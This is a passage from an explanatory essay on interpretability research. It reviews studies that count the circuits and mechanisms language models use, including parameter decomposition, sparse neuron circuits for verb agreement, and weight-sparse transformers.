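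The pieces may overlap anyway, and some matrices in the first and last layers could hold more than 768 pieces. VPD may also miss mechanisms that are too rare or too weak to affect its training. But most of the pieces found so far would fit without overlapping. The model may use few of them per token simply because different texts require different knowledge. Knowledge of pronouns is of no use right after a line of computer code, whether or not it would interfere with knowledge of code.

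Larger models store much more knowledge, so they are more likely to be short of capacity. The evidence on how well VPD works on larger models is limited and not encouraging. In the Gemma 2 2B matrix that Cao and colleagues studied, a language model found no recognisable theme in the pieces VPD produced.

### Circuits for a single task

Other researchers count the parts a model needs for one task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the relative probability of the two verbs, kept the highest-ranked ones and froze the rest at their average activations.

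About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and freezing them removed it almost completely. Earlier work had found neurons to be a poor basis for circuits, partly because it measured the output a layer of neurons passes to the rest of the model instead of the neurons' activations. Circuits built from those outputs had to be about 100 times as large. With activations and a better way of estimating effects, neurons did as well as the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

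This fits Linsefors's prediction that each circuit relies on a small share of the neurons. But we can't infer how many mechanisms the model uses on an input, because the 200 neurons only account for the choice between a singular and a plural verb. The model must also detect that a verb comes next, that the text is in English and so on. The method is most likely to miss mechanisms that are always on. If a neuron has the same activation in all the test sentences, replacing that activation with its average changes nothing, so the method leaves the neuron out of the circuit however important it is.

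Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the training instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They devised 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to end a string, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one.

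These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on general text. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects that a string has begun, another detects which kind of mark began it, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so most of their connections are not used for this task.

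Gao and colleagues measure a circuit's size mainly by its connections, the non-zero weights between its nodes. Part of the reduction in circuit size therefore follows from the training, since a model with few non-zero weights has few connections to count. More importantly, their constraint limits how many non-zero weights the model has, not how many it uses at once, so a model with very few could still use all of them on every token. Sparser models also predict text less well at a given size, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

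### Density and mechanisms in the same network

None of these studies measured both the density of features and the number of active mechanisms in one trained network. Bushnaq and colleagues counted pieces of the weights, but they chose the number of active units in the transcoders they trained on the same model. Sun and colleagues and Deng and colleagues measured dense directions but did not count the mechanisms that read them. Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights also made the activations sparser, so the two kinds of sparsity may tend to occur together. However, they also required some sparsity in the activations, and their weights are sparse in total rather than per input.

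*Interpretability in Parameter Space* includes one network for which we know both how dense the main feature is and how many mechanisms each input uses, because the experimenters wrote its weights by hand. The main feature, x, is a number between 0 and 5 that is present in every input. There are also four gates, each on for 5% of inputs, and each gate adds a different wavy function of x to the output when it is on. On average, only 0.2 functions are active per input. APD separated the four functions approximately, with some weights in the wrong component. This was the best of many runs, and small changes to the settings often spoiled the result. Each function also had ten neurons to itself, so the example has a dense feature and rarely active mechanisms but no superposition.

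The closest example of this in a trained model is a circuit from Gao and colleagues that determines whether a Python list ends with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and stores it as a measure of how deeply the lists are nested. This average stays above zero after the first opening bracket, so the feature is probably on for a large share of tokens. A second attention head reads the average but responds only when it is high enough to indicate a nested list.

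Gao and colleagues tested this account by making the lists longer, which dilutes the average. The model began to omit the second bracket, and ordinary models of similar ability did too. They did not measure how often the feature and the second head are active, but in this circuit a value that is nearly always present seems to drive a mechanism that the model needs only occasionally.
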